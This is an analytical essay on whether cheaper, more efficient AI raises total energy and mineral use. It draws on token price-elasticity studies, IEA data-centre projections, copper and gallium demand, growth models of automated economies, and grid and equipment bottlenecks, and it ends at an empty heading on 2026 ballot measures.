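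How much demand responds to an efficiency gain also depends on what the gain saves besides electricity. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, according to the IEA. At $45,000 spread over five years, that is $9,000 a year, while the electricity to run one kilowatt all year costs about $700 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity is about 7% of the combined cost, so a chip that used half the power at the same price and speed would make each task less than 4% cheaper. Even with a demand elasticity of 1.1, the rebound would be about 4%.

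Better software saves chip time as well as power. If the same chip can handle twice as many tasks, the equipment and electricity costs per task both halve, and the price can fall by nearly as much. The IEA finds that software has produced some of the largest and fastest savings so far. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that better low-level code helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20%, and that the company's efficiency work is speeding up as its models become able to work more autonomously.

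### How buyers respond to cheaper tokens

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how token use responds to price in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They reason that if competition keeps prices equal to costs, total spending measures the resources that AI uses. A fall in cost raises spending only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

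Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one service. They looked at open models, which anyone may download and run, because several companies often host the same one at different prices. A simple comparison of cheap and expensive models would be misleading, because expensive models tend to be better and attract customers for that reason.

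The study used 32,539 daily observations to test whether a host gained business when its price fell relative to other hosts of the same model. It controlled for lasting differences between hosts, as well as speed and the amount of text a host accepts. A 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens. The estimate was only 0.55% when the analysis ignored differences between models.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox does not hold in the short run, despite an elasticity of 1.11. Some of a cheap host's new business comes from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and is probably below 1.

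The argument is sound, but the estimate is less certain, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response is automatic. On the other hand, a busy host may raise its price, which would hide part of the response. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, is a later version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer mentions an elasticity.

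Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and found an average elasticity of 0.78 for groups of similar models. This figure includes some switching between products, so it too suggests a market elasticity below 1.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that use barely responded to price. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But this estimate compares models of very different quality, which Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. Aubakirova and colleagues also saw some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models, which developers built into many products, but they did not test for it formally.

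The choice of elasticity matters greatly when prices fall this fast. The table shows what happens if both the price and the energy per task fall tenfold.

| Elasticity | Use | Spending and energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.15 times | 0.11 times |
| 0.78 | 6.0 times | 0.60 times |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 3.2 times |

With an elasticity of 1.1, use rises 12.6-fold, while spending and energy use rise only 26%. The margin of error in the Demirer estimate ranges from a halving of energy use to more than a tripling.

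Energy use would grow less than spending if companies kept part of the saving instead of passing it all on through lower prices. This may have happened recently, since the IEA reports that providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year. If AI did 15 times as much work for five times the money, the average price per task fell to a third while energy per task fell to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1.1, this price cut raises use 3.3 times, but total energy use still falls by two thirds because each task needs so much less energy. This is only a rough illustration because the revenue and electricity figures cover different groups of companies.

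### A large discount in 2026

A sale in the summer of 2026 shows more directly how buyers react to a large price cut. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes temporary discounts on two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, so from then until the sale ended, Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less.

Daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and use of Luna 13.8 times. Use of a third model, Sol, which stayed at full price, grew by only 11%, so a general rise in demand explains little of these increases. The figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. These are slight underestimates because the discounts were smaller for the first three days.

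As with the competing hosts, these elasticities are for single products. OpenRouter says that about three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies. However, a model's share can fall while its use grows, and most other developers' models processed more tokens during the sale than before it. At least part of the extra use of Terra and Luna may therefore have been new.

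Token use rose after the temporary discounts ended, which is harder to explain as a simple response to price. Luna's price doubled from a tenth to a fifth of its original level, and Terra's also doubled, but over the next six days the two models together processed 38% more tokens a day than during the sale. Only about a third of customers stayed, so some of them must have been very large users. Developers may have used the sale period to build and test their software and then started using it more heavily, but six days is too short a period to be sure.

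### Longer-run responses and new uses

Demirer and colleagues accept that the long-run response could be larger, because firms take time to decide how to use AI. Responses to daily price changes cannot show, for example, whether a bank will redesign its customer service over two years. Their data also leave out people who use chatbots directly, and nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter was for programming.

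A study that compares hosts of the same model also excludes, by design, customers' upgrades to better models. The lowest price for performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because many of them moved to better models. If the better model uses more energy, upgrading offsets some of the efficiency gain even when customers ask no extra questions.

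Upgrading to more capable models has limits, though. Demirer and colleagues found that most use was of models that performed well below the best available. Translation needs less capable models than programming does, and people who already get good translations have little reason to pay for a better model.

Their evidence on new models suggests that low prices create new uses. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast Google model that was not among the most capable, drew few users away from other models, and total use grew with it. Other events in the same weeks could have contributed to these changes.

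Demand also saturates differently for agents. A person can read only so many answers in a day, much as a household wants only so much heating, but an agent can work through the night with nobody waiting for the result. If AI-focused data centres did nothing else, the 150 TWh they used in 2025 would be enough for about 8 billion agent tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each, or about one for every person on Earth. Demand might not stop there if each task were useful and cost a few cents.

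Efficiency gains may affect demand for training differently from demand for tokens. If a company can train the same model with a tenth of the computing, it can save the money or train a larger model, and competition gives it a strong reason to train the larger one. Estimates based on token sales do not include this effect on training.

### Why electricity use stayed almost flat in the 2010s

Electricity use does not always rise much when computing becomes more efficient. Eric Masanet and co-authors estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Their computing output grew about 6.5-fold over the same period, which implies that energy per unit of computing fell about sixfold.

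Much of this came from replacing wasteful equipment. Many companies had their own server rooms, where machines sat idle for most of the day and old cooling systems used a lot of power. As these companies moved to large cloud data centres, operators could run several customers' programs on one machine and cool the building far more efficiently.

Flat electricity use is consistent with a large rebound. If efficiency gains had caused all the growth in computing, the rebound would have been slightly above 100%. It seems unlikely that they caused all of it, since smartphones, faster internet connections and online video would have increased demand anyway. The 2010s are still good evidence that computing can become more efficient without total electricity use rising quickly.

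Some of those savings are no longer available. According to the IEA, older data centres use 50 to 70% as much energy for cooling and other overheads as for computing, while the best large ones use 10 to 20%. Cutting overheads from 60% to 20% saves a quarter of a site's electricity. Cutting them from 20% to zero, which is impossible in practice, would save only a sixth of the remaining electricity.

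A few large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and planned to invest about 75% more in 2026. They are building for the demand they expect from future AI, rather than waiting for users to respond to current prices. If that demand does not appear, some of the chips may sit idle, and electricity use will be lower than forecast.

### Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford's argument

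Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford make the best-known case for applying the Jevons paradox to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They argue that both sides of the debate over AI's environmental impact tend to leave out what happens when AI gets cheaper and changes how people work, shop and travel. One side counts the electricity and water that data centres use, while the other lists ways AI could help the climate.

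"From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects" argues that efficiency alone cannot guarantee less environmental harm, because its effect depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits. A company that can answer questions with less computing may add AI to every search or product instead of shutting down servers. The paper calls for research that combines measurements of a product's whole life, from mining to disposal, with studies of how people and markets respond.

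AI companies seem to expect lower prices to increase AI use. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that AI use would skyrocket, which he presented as good news for the industry. OpenAI says that its lower prices for Luna and Terra make high-volume work economical at much greater scale.

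The best reply is that rising use does not make efficiency harmful. Much of AI's growth comes from new abilities that people would want even if models were inefficient. If energy per task had stayed at its 2024 level, the work AI did in 2025 would have taken ten times as much electricity. Most estimates also put the market's short-run price elasticity of demand below 1, so lower prices alone would not raise energy use.

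This reply answers the claim that efficiency causes backfire, which remains unproven for AI. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that efficiency will not reduce AI's total energy use, which is the main claim Luccioni and co-authors need. Even without a rebound, total use would rise if demand grew fast enough for other reasons.

They describe how rebound could occur but do not estimate its size, so a government could not use their argument to judge whether a 20% efficiency gain would save 15% of the electricity or none.

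### Projections to 2030 and 2035

In the IEA's central projection from early 2026, data centres use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand until then. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

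The IEA bases its projections on how many servers manufacturers expect to ship rather than on guesses about how many questions people will ask, so the projections are fairly reliable for the next few years. Their range is much wider after 2030. The agency's 2025 report gave four cases for 2035, and its 2026 update kept the same framework.

| Case | Use in 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | about 700 TWh | Slower adoption and less investment |
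| High Efficiency | about 970 TWh | Same demand as the Base Case, less energy per task |
| Base | about 1,200 TWh | Present trends and gradual easing of bottlenecks |
| Lift-Off | about 1,700 TWh | Faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks |

Data centres would use about 4.4% of the world's electricity in the Lift-Off scenario, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. In its 2026 update, the IEA says use after 2030 could be higher still if energy-intensive kinds of AI spread quickly.

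The High Efficiency case assumes that demand follows the same path as in the Base Case, so it excludes rebound. The difference of about 230 TWh between the two cases is therefore the expected saving before rebound. A rebound of 50% would reduce it to about 115 TWh.

These are modest amounts for fuel extraction. If gas power stations with an efficiency of 50% supplied all the extra electricity that data centres need by 2030 in the central projection, they would burn about 3.3 exajoules of gas a year, roughly 0.7% of current world fossil fuel use. Even the Lift-Off case, run entirely on extra gas, would add less than 2% by 2035. The IEA's estimate for the energy effect of AI-driven economic growth, 6 to 19 exajoules, is larger than either central figure for data centres.

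The actual increase in fuel use should be smaller, because wind, solar and nuclear power will supply part of the electricity. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. A contract reduces fuel use only if it leads to a wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built. If a data centre takes power that would have replaced coal elsewhere, the coal plant keeps running.

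Some developers are also building their own gas power stations. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this capacity to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It projects that data centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### Copper, gallium and helium

Data centres need copper for power cables, transformers and cooling equipment. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that data centres would account for about 2% of world demand for both copper and silicon in 2030. Their estimated share of demand that year was about 3% for rare earths, which are used in the magnets of fans and disk drives, and more than 10% for gallium, a metal used in power electronics.

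A rough calculation supports the copper figure. The industry often cites a Microsoft data centre in Chicago that used about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. The IEA expects companies to add about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. At the Chicago rate, those servers would require 540,000 tonnes of copper a year, a little over 2% of the roughly 23 million tonnes that mines now produce. This estimate leaves out cooling capacity, ordinary servers and new power lines outside the site. But newer designs may use less copper per megawatt because they carry power at higher voltages.

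With the 20-year copper elasticities used earlier, mines would supply about 420,000 tonnes of that copper by raising output, and other buyers would cut their purchases by the remaining 120,000 tonnes as the price rose. At an ore grade of 0.5%, the extra output would take about 84 million tonnes of ore, less than 1% of the metal ore the world extracts.

Data centres' share of copper demand could grow. The mining company BHP expects them to use about 3 million tonnes of copper a year by 2050, six times as much as in the mid-2020s and 6 to 7% of total demand. BHP sells copper, so it has an interest in high forecasts, but the figure looks possible if data centres keep growing after 2030.

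Gallium's larger share overstates its effect on mining. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, and refiners recover it from bauxite that companies mine for aluminium. A higher gallium price therefore mainly encourages refiners to recover more from the same rock. The risk for AI companies is that China, which produces nearly all gallium, will restrict exports again.

Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment, and the IEA says nothing can replace it in making advanced AI chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 war damaged its plants. Producers separate helium from natural gas. Demand from chipmakers can raise its price sharply, but few companies drill for more because helium earns them too little compared with natural gas.

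More efficient chips can increase the use of metals even when they save electricity. A company must buy the new chips to get the saving, and when power is scarce it may scrap working servers to make room for them. If it replaces its servers every three years instead of every six, it needs twice as many over time to keep the same number in use, and therefore twice as much metal for servers, although the building's cables and transformers can stay. Recycling would recover much of the copper but little of the gallium, because each chip contains so little of it.

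## Combined effect if AI takes over most work

If AI and robots took over most work, mines would probably produce several times as much metal as they do now, more because of a larger economy than because of cheaper mining. Fossil fuel extraction could rise or fall. An automated economy could run on solar or nuclear power instead, but it would probably grow more slowly that way.

### Growth, savings and cheaper extraction in one market

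AI can change the demand for a commodity and the cost of extracting it at the same time. Let g be the change in the amount that buyers want at a given price. Adding it to the extraction rule, where k is the cost saving as a fraction of the price and es and ed are the elasticities of supply and demand, gives

change in price = (g − es × k) ÷ (es + ed)

change in output = es × (g + ed × k) ÷ (es + ed)

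The table uses a g of 10%, a k of 10%, an es of 1 and an ed of 0.4.

| | Change in price | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | +7.1% | +7.1% |
| Cheaper extraction alone | −7.1% | +2.9% |
| Both | 0% | +10.0% |

Growth alone raises the price, so buyers purchase less than they would at the old price. When extraction also gets cheaper, the price stays the same and they buy the full extra 10%. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, a given percentage of growth raises output 2.5 times as much as the same percentage of cost saving (1 ÷ 0.4). For oil, with a demand elasticity of 0.2, it raises output five times as much.

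Resource savings reduce g. If growth adds 10% to demand but AI lets buyers use 6% less, g is 4% and output rises by 5.7%. To keep output from rising, the savings would have to reach 14%, with 10 points to offset growth and 4 to offset cheaper extraction.

These savings are what remains after direct rebound. If greater use of the service cancels 30% of each saving, engineers would have to find savings of 20% to achieve a net 14%. Applying the economy-wide rebound of 50 to 100% here would count the effects of lower resource prices and economic growth twice, because the formula already includes them separately.

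### Free labour and cheap machines

The formula works for changes of a few per cent. For large changes, a version with constant elasticities is more accurate:

new output ÷ old output = G^(es ÷ (es + ed)) × C^(−es × ed ÷ (es + ed))

G is the new demand at a given price divided by the old demand at that price, and C is the new extraction cost divided by the old cost.

Even this version can be badly wrong, because elasticities change as people get richer and prices fall, as they did for lighting in Britain. Once an input is very cheap, its price also matters little, because other inputs make up nearly all of the cost.

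If wages are 30% of a mine's costs and robots do all the work for free, the mine's costs fall by only 30%, because it still has to pay for trucks, fuel and explosives. Halving the cost of labour saves 15% of the total, halving it again saves another 7.5%, and the next halving saves less than 4%. With the same elasticities as before, free labour raises output by 11%.

The saving is larger if automated factories also make the trucks. Suppose labour is 30% of the mine's costs, machines and supplies are 60%, and land, royalties and other things that no factory can make are 10%. Suppose also that the mine's suppliers, and their suppliers, have the same mix of costs. Free labour first reduces everyone's costs to 70% of their original level. Machines and supplies then cost 70% of what they did, which reduces the mine's costs to 52% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1). The next round reduces them to 41%, and they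 settle at 25%, the level C at which C = 0.6C + 0.1. Output rises by 49%.

Higher interest rates could cancel much of this saving. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the interest rate has to match what investors could earn by building more machines. If a truck loses 10% of its value each year, owning it costs 15% of its price a year at an interest rate of 5%, and 60% at an interest rate of 50%. At the higher rate, a truck bought for a quarter of the old price would therefore cost as much to own as before.

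Growth would matter more than any of these cost savings. If demand at a given price grew tenfold, output would rise 5.2-fold with no change in costs and 7.7-fold if costs also fell by 75%. These results depend heavily on the supply elasticity, es, which made little difference when only costs changed. The 7.7-fold increase becomes 4.9-fold if es is 0.5 and 12.4-fold if it is 3.

### Growth models with few or no workers

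A company that buys twice as many excavators but hires no more drivers gets little extra digging done. Trammell and Korinek examine what happens to growth once machines can replace the drivers as well. In their simplest model,

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is output per worker. A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Machines can then go on multiplying even if the workforce and technology stay the same.

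Land and minerals could still end this growth. If nothing can replace them adequately, output eventually stalls and nearly all income goes to their owners. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. They concentrate on a milder case, in which producers can always use more machines to make up for scarce land or ore. In the long run,

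growth of output = growth of technology ÷ resources' share of income

If technology improves by 1% a year and the resource share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% while workers are still needed. If the share is 10%, it grows by 10% a year.

The model holds the quantity of natural resources fixed, so it cannot predict how much people would mine. In the model, output can grow by 20% a year without any increase in extraction. The 5% share may also change. If ore is hard to replace, its share of income would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would slow.

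In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect much slower growth because production has "weak links". Every task in their model is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, doing unlimited amounts of the tasks that now make up 30% of costs would raise output by only 43%. In a preliminary simulation based on American business since 1950, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume instead that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

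Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. They call this step "heroic", but their main argument does not depend on it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth can accelerate tenfold only if automation is complete, after which output grows in line with computing and robots.

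Neither model includes minerals or fuel as a separate input. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, also leaves out resource bottlenecks. According to its documentation, adding them could substantially change how soon and how widely firms use AI. These models therefore give GDP growth, and we can only guess extraction from that. The guess could be too low, because a shortage of nurses or teachers would hold back GDP without stopping robots from mining ore.

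### Binder's automated industrial economy

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates the fastest rate at which factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves if robots did all the work and there were no other new technology. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out.

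The table adds one obstacle at a time, with factories running around the clock.

| Assumption added | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| The economy has to build robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment per unit of output | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to become useful, and new buildings take six months | 1.2 years |
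| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast output grows, because robots are cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly 24 hours a day, replacing about four full-time employees. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would still double in about 1.5 years, before accounting for the later obstacles.

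An economy growing this fast would use much more metal per dollar of output than today's. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% of output to 6.7%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The doubling times apply only after the economy has changed in this way. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

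Binder also estimated what a larger economy would need from the ground.

| | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of the poorest copper ore mined | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Equipment per tonne of copper mined, relative to today | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Equipment per tonne of iron mined, relative to today | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Oil needed (about 1,500 billion barrels remain) | 700 to 1,000 billion barrels | 2,500 to 3,500 billion | More than exists |
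| Gas needed (about 790 trillion cubic metres remain) | 75 trillion cubic metres | 300 trillion | 675 trillion |

Oil would run short first. Doubling the economy would take 19 to 27 years' worth of present oil production, and there is not enough oil left to make the economy five times as large. A commenter on the article at LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that companies already make oil from gas and coal, which would extend supplies at a higher cost.

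Metals would last longer, though copper mining may reach a limit at an ore grade of about 0.1%. Below that, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. In Binder's model, even large increases in the cost of metal mining slow the economy only slightly, because mining is a small part of total output. The model does not include land.

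### Can mines expand that fast?

The amounts are enormous compared with what mines produce now. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, and most of it is still in use. Doubling everything that contains copper would therefore take another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of present production. Mining that much in four years would require almost nine times the present annual output. (The industries that Binder's economy needs most could double with less, since they do not include housing.)

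Past behaviour suggests that mining companies would struggle to increase copper output ninefold in four years. Copper's 20-year supply elasticity of 0.86 implies that the price would have to rise about twelvefold, even if producers had 20 years to respond. That figure is a long extrapolation, because no one has seen a ninefold increase in so short a time. In Binder's model, by contrast, the copper needed to double the economy takes only 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. Robots could shorten construction, but that is only a small part of the wait between discovery and production.

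*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same feedback loop, in which robots extract materials and build factories that make more robots, and predicts that it will continue until natural resources become scarce. Both works show that rapid growth is physically conceivable. Grilo objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses provide very little evidence about how likely such growth is.

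The apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about when automation will be complete. They estimate how quickly it will spread, while Binder starts from the point when machines can do all the work in industry. Binder argues that a few missing tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if the workers can learn the remaining task and machines can do the other 19.

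Energy sets a more distant limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider what would happen if AI raised the growth of energy demand from about 3% a year to 15%. The coal, oil and gas resources they list could supply all the world's energy for about 115 years at 3% growth, or 34 years at 15%. Energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the planet after about 300 years at 3%, or 60 at 15%. But the 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres, which use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so applying it to all energy use assumes that data centres keep growing at that rate until they dominate demand, around 2050 by the paper's estimate.

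### Reasons demand for materials might grow slowly

Richer people may prefer to spend their money on medical care or games rather than on more concrete. That would fit the material footprint of high-income countries, which has stayed roughly level. If everyone alive in 2024 had those countries' average footprint of about 23.3 tonnes per person a year, the world would use 189 billion tonnes a year, only 64% more than in 2022.

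Binder expects far greater demand. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and cheap production would also let more people afford custom-built mansions. Part of the difference is that a wealthy American consumes much more than the average resident of a rich country. The evidence of a level footprint also comes from an economy where builders have to be paid. A family content with its house at present prices might want a much larger one if robots could build it for a quarter of the cost.

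Demand would also come from countries and companies, which might keep building factories so as not to fall behind their rivals. In an example from Binder, two countries start with equal productive capacity, which can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the capacity of the second after two years. Governments that fear being outproduced in weapons would find it hard to stop building once their citizens had enough goods.

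Resource shortages could hold back growth and would limit how far extraction can rise, but they would not by themselves reduce extraction below its present level. In the market formula, if mines cannot expand at all, es is zero and growth raises only the price. Depletion can reduce extraction later, as would eventually happen with oil.

Recycling can replace little mining while the economy is growing quickly. Suppose copper stays in use for 30 years and recyclers then recover 90% of it. If demand is constant, scrap supplies 90% of the copper that manufacturers need. If demand grows by 3% a year, scrap supplies only 37%, because it comes from products made 30 years earlier, when people used less copper. If demand doubles every 2.2 years, scrap supplies less than 0.01%. AI could make sorting scrap much cheaper without changing this result, because the supply of scrap is limited mainly by how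 little copper was in use three decades before.

Substitution can reduce mining more quickly. An aluminium cable weighs half as much as a copper cable that carries the same current. Half a tonne of aluminium takes two or three tonnes of ore, whereas a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes at present grades. However, smelting that much aluminium takes about 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the switch could increase fuel use if the power came from coal or gas.

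Other materials are harder to replace. Oman and colleagues list steel, cement, plastics, fertilisers, aviation and shipping among the growing sectors where they see no zero-emission substitute that could soon be used on a large scale. AI research might find such substitutes, or it might lead to inventions that create new uses for metals. Binder assumes no new technology, which leaves out both possibilities.

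### What would make extraction fall

Extraction falls only if savings, saturation and substitution together reduce demand by more than growth and cheaper mining increase it. If output grows tenfold and mining costs do not change, resource use per unit of output has to fall by more than 90%. If mining costs also fall by 75%, resource use per unit has to fall by more than 94%.

The time available for a 94% reduction matters as much as its size. The world's extraction per dollar of output has fallen by about 0.8% a year since 1970, and at that pace the reduction would take more than 350 years. Output that doubled every 2.2 years would grow tenfold in a little over seven years. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, where growth reaches 2.5% a year, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by about 2.4% a year to keep extraction level. That is three times the past rate, but much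 easier to imagine than the reduction needed in the faster case.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) suggest in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that AI's net effect on energy use could reverse over time. At first, AI would save far more energy than it uses, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. Later, AI-run industry would expand until its own energy use exceeded the savings. In their illustration, this happens when AI manages between three and ten times as much production as people do now, but they have no data to support those numbers.

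For metals, the outcome depends mostly on whether automation extends to physical work and whether people, companies and governments keep wanting more physical things. If AI replaced only office workers, or if demand for buildings and machines levelled off, efficiency savings would be much more likely to offset any growth in demand for metal.

Fossil fuels are different because an economy can grow without them. In Binder's model, before accounting for construction delays and consumption, output doubles in about 0.9 years with fossil fuels, 1.4 years with nuclear power, and about 1.5 years with solar power and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030. Even if oil and gas needed five times as much equipment to produce, output would double in 1.2 years, still faster than with nuclear or with solar and storage. Owners who cared only about speed would burn fuel unless governments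 stopped them. Solar power without batteries nearly matches fossil fuels, at about 1.0 years, so cheaper storage could remove most of this advantage. But another commenter on the LessWrong page objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and adding batteries would further slow growth with solar power.

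## Limits on growth: power supply, permits, taxes and caps

A binding limit on power or fuel keeps total use from rising, however strongly people respond to an efficiency gain. Most of the limits on data centres in 2026 come from scarce equipment and slow construction, and should ease over the next decade or so. A tax or cap on fuel could last longer and would also apply to the extra use that comes from cheaper labour and economic growth. It would have little effect if only a few countries adopted it.

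### Rebound when power is scarce

Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt (MW) grid connection and more customers than it can serve. Its engineers halve the energy needed per task. The site takes on the waiting customers, does twice as much work and still draws 100 MW, when it would have drawn 50 MW if the number of tasks had stayed the same. The rebound is 100%, and it cannot rise further without a bigger connection. Better cooling has a similar effect. If the site cuts cooling and other overheads from 60% to 20% of the power its computers use, it can run a third more computing on the same connection.

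The whole saving disappears only if demand is high enough for the site to use its full grid connection again. Suppose a site uses all of its 100 MW connection, and customers want 1.6 times as much work as it can do. Efficiency then doubles, and lower prices raise demand to 1.9 times the site's original output. The site now needs 95 MW, so the connection no longer limits it. It saves 5 MW instead of the 50 MW it would have saved at its original output, which is a rebound of 90%.

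The effect of an efficiency gain also depends on which resource is scarce. If a shortage of memory chips limits how many servers a company can install, servers that do the same work with half the power will halve its electricity use. But software that doubles the number of tasks each server can do will save no electricity, because customers are waiting for the extra capacity.

If one data centre doubles its output per megawatt and the price of AI stays the same, it earns twice as much from each megawatt, so its owner would pay more for a larger connection. But if every data centre doubles its output, the price of AI falls. Revenue per megawatt then rises by 26% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but falls by 18% if it is 0.78, Lisk's estimate for groups of similar models. An efficiency gain across the industry therefore makes power more valuable only if the elasticity is above 1, which is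 also the condition for backfire. New users and new abilities can make power more valuable at any elasticity.

AI companies can afford to pay a lot to get around a limit. At the costs given earlier, the building and equipment for a 100 MW site cost about $900 million a year and the electricity about $70 million. Paying double for power would add $70 million a year, far less than it costs to leave a finished site idle. Technology companies have also begun to support new sources of power, and the IEA reports that their agreements to buy electricity from planned small nuclear reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts (GW). Very few such reactors are running anywhere, so these deals will not ease the shortage soon.

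### Shortages of grid connections and equipment

Grid connections have the longest waits, five to ten years in many places according to the IEA. The agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres. It estimates that up to 1,600 GW could connect in the near term if grid companies got more out of existing lines and regulators allowed more flexible connections.

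Flexible connections help because a grid has to be large enough for the few hours of highest demand. A data centre that agreed to run on batteries or shut down for 100 hours a year would give up about 1% of its annual grid electricity and might connect years earlier. A limit on peak power can therefore leave a lot of room for annual electricity use to grow.

Developers want far more power than the grid can deliver in some places, including Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the *World Energy Outlook*. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, and the IEA warns that queues are a poor guide to future demand.

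The outlook also includes 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 GW (reported in Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). At full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Some developers plan to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that they need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. They need the extra capacity because some machines will always be out of service and because an AI data centre's power use can swing by more than half within a second. Idle spare generators burn little fuel, but they take turbines that power companies also want. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a new turbine can take about five years to arrive. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned in the United States have started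 clearing land or building.

High-end memory chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories can make enough of them each year for at most about 25 GW of AI servers. Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which can strain supplies in dry areas. Closed cooling systems need much less water but usually more electricity, so limiting water use can increase fuel use.

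| Limit | How long it may last | How companies or governments could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Until at least the end of 2027 | New factories, which take about two years |
| Transformers | Two to three years' wait | More manufacturing |
| Gas turbines | About five years' wait | More manufacturing, or other sources of power |
| Grid connections | Five to ten years' wait in many places | New lines, batteries and flexible connections |
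| Water | Depends on the site | Different cooling, or a wetter location |
| Local bans and moratoriums | Until voters or governments change them | Lower bills, less pollution, or political pressure |

The first four limits in the table are temporary. Governments and companies are trying to remove them, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. Limits on water use or local construction can reflect a choice to protect the environment, though many also serve other purposes.

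### The ballot measures of November 2026

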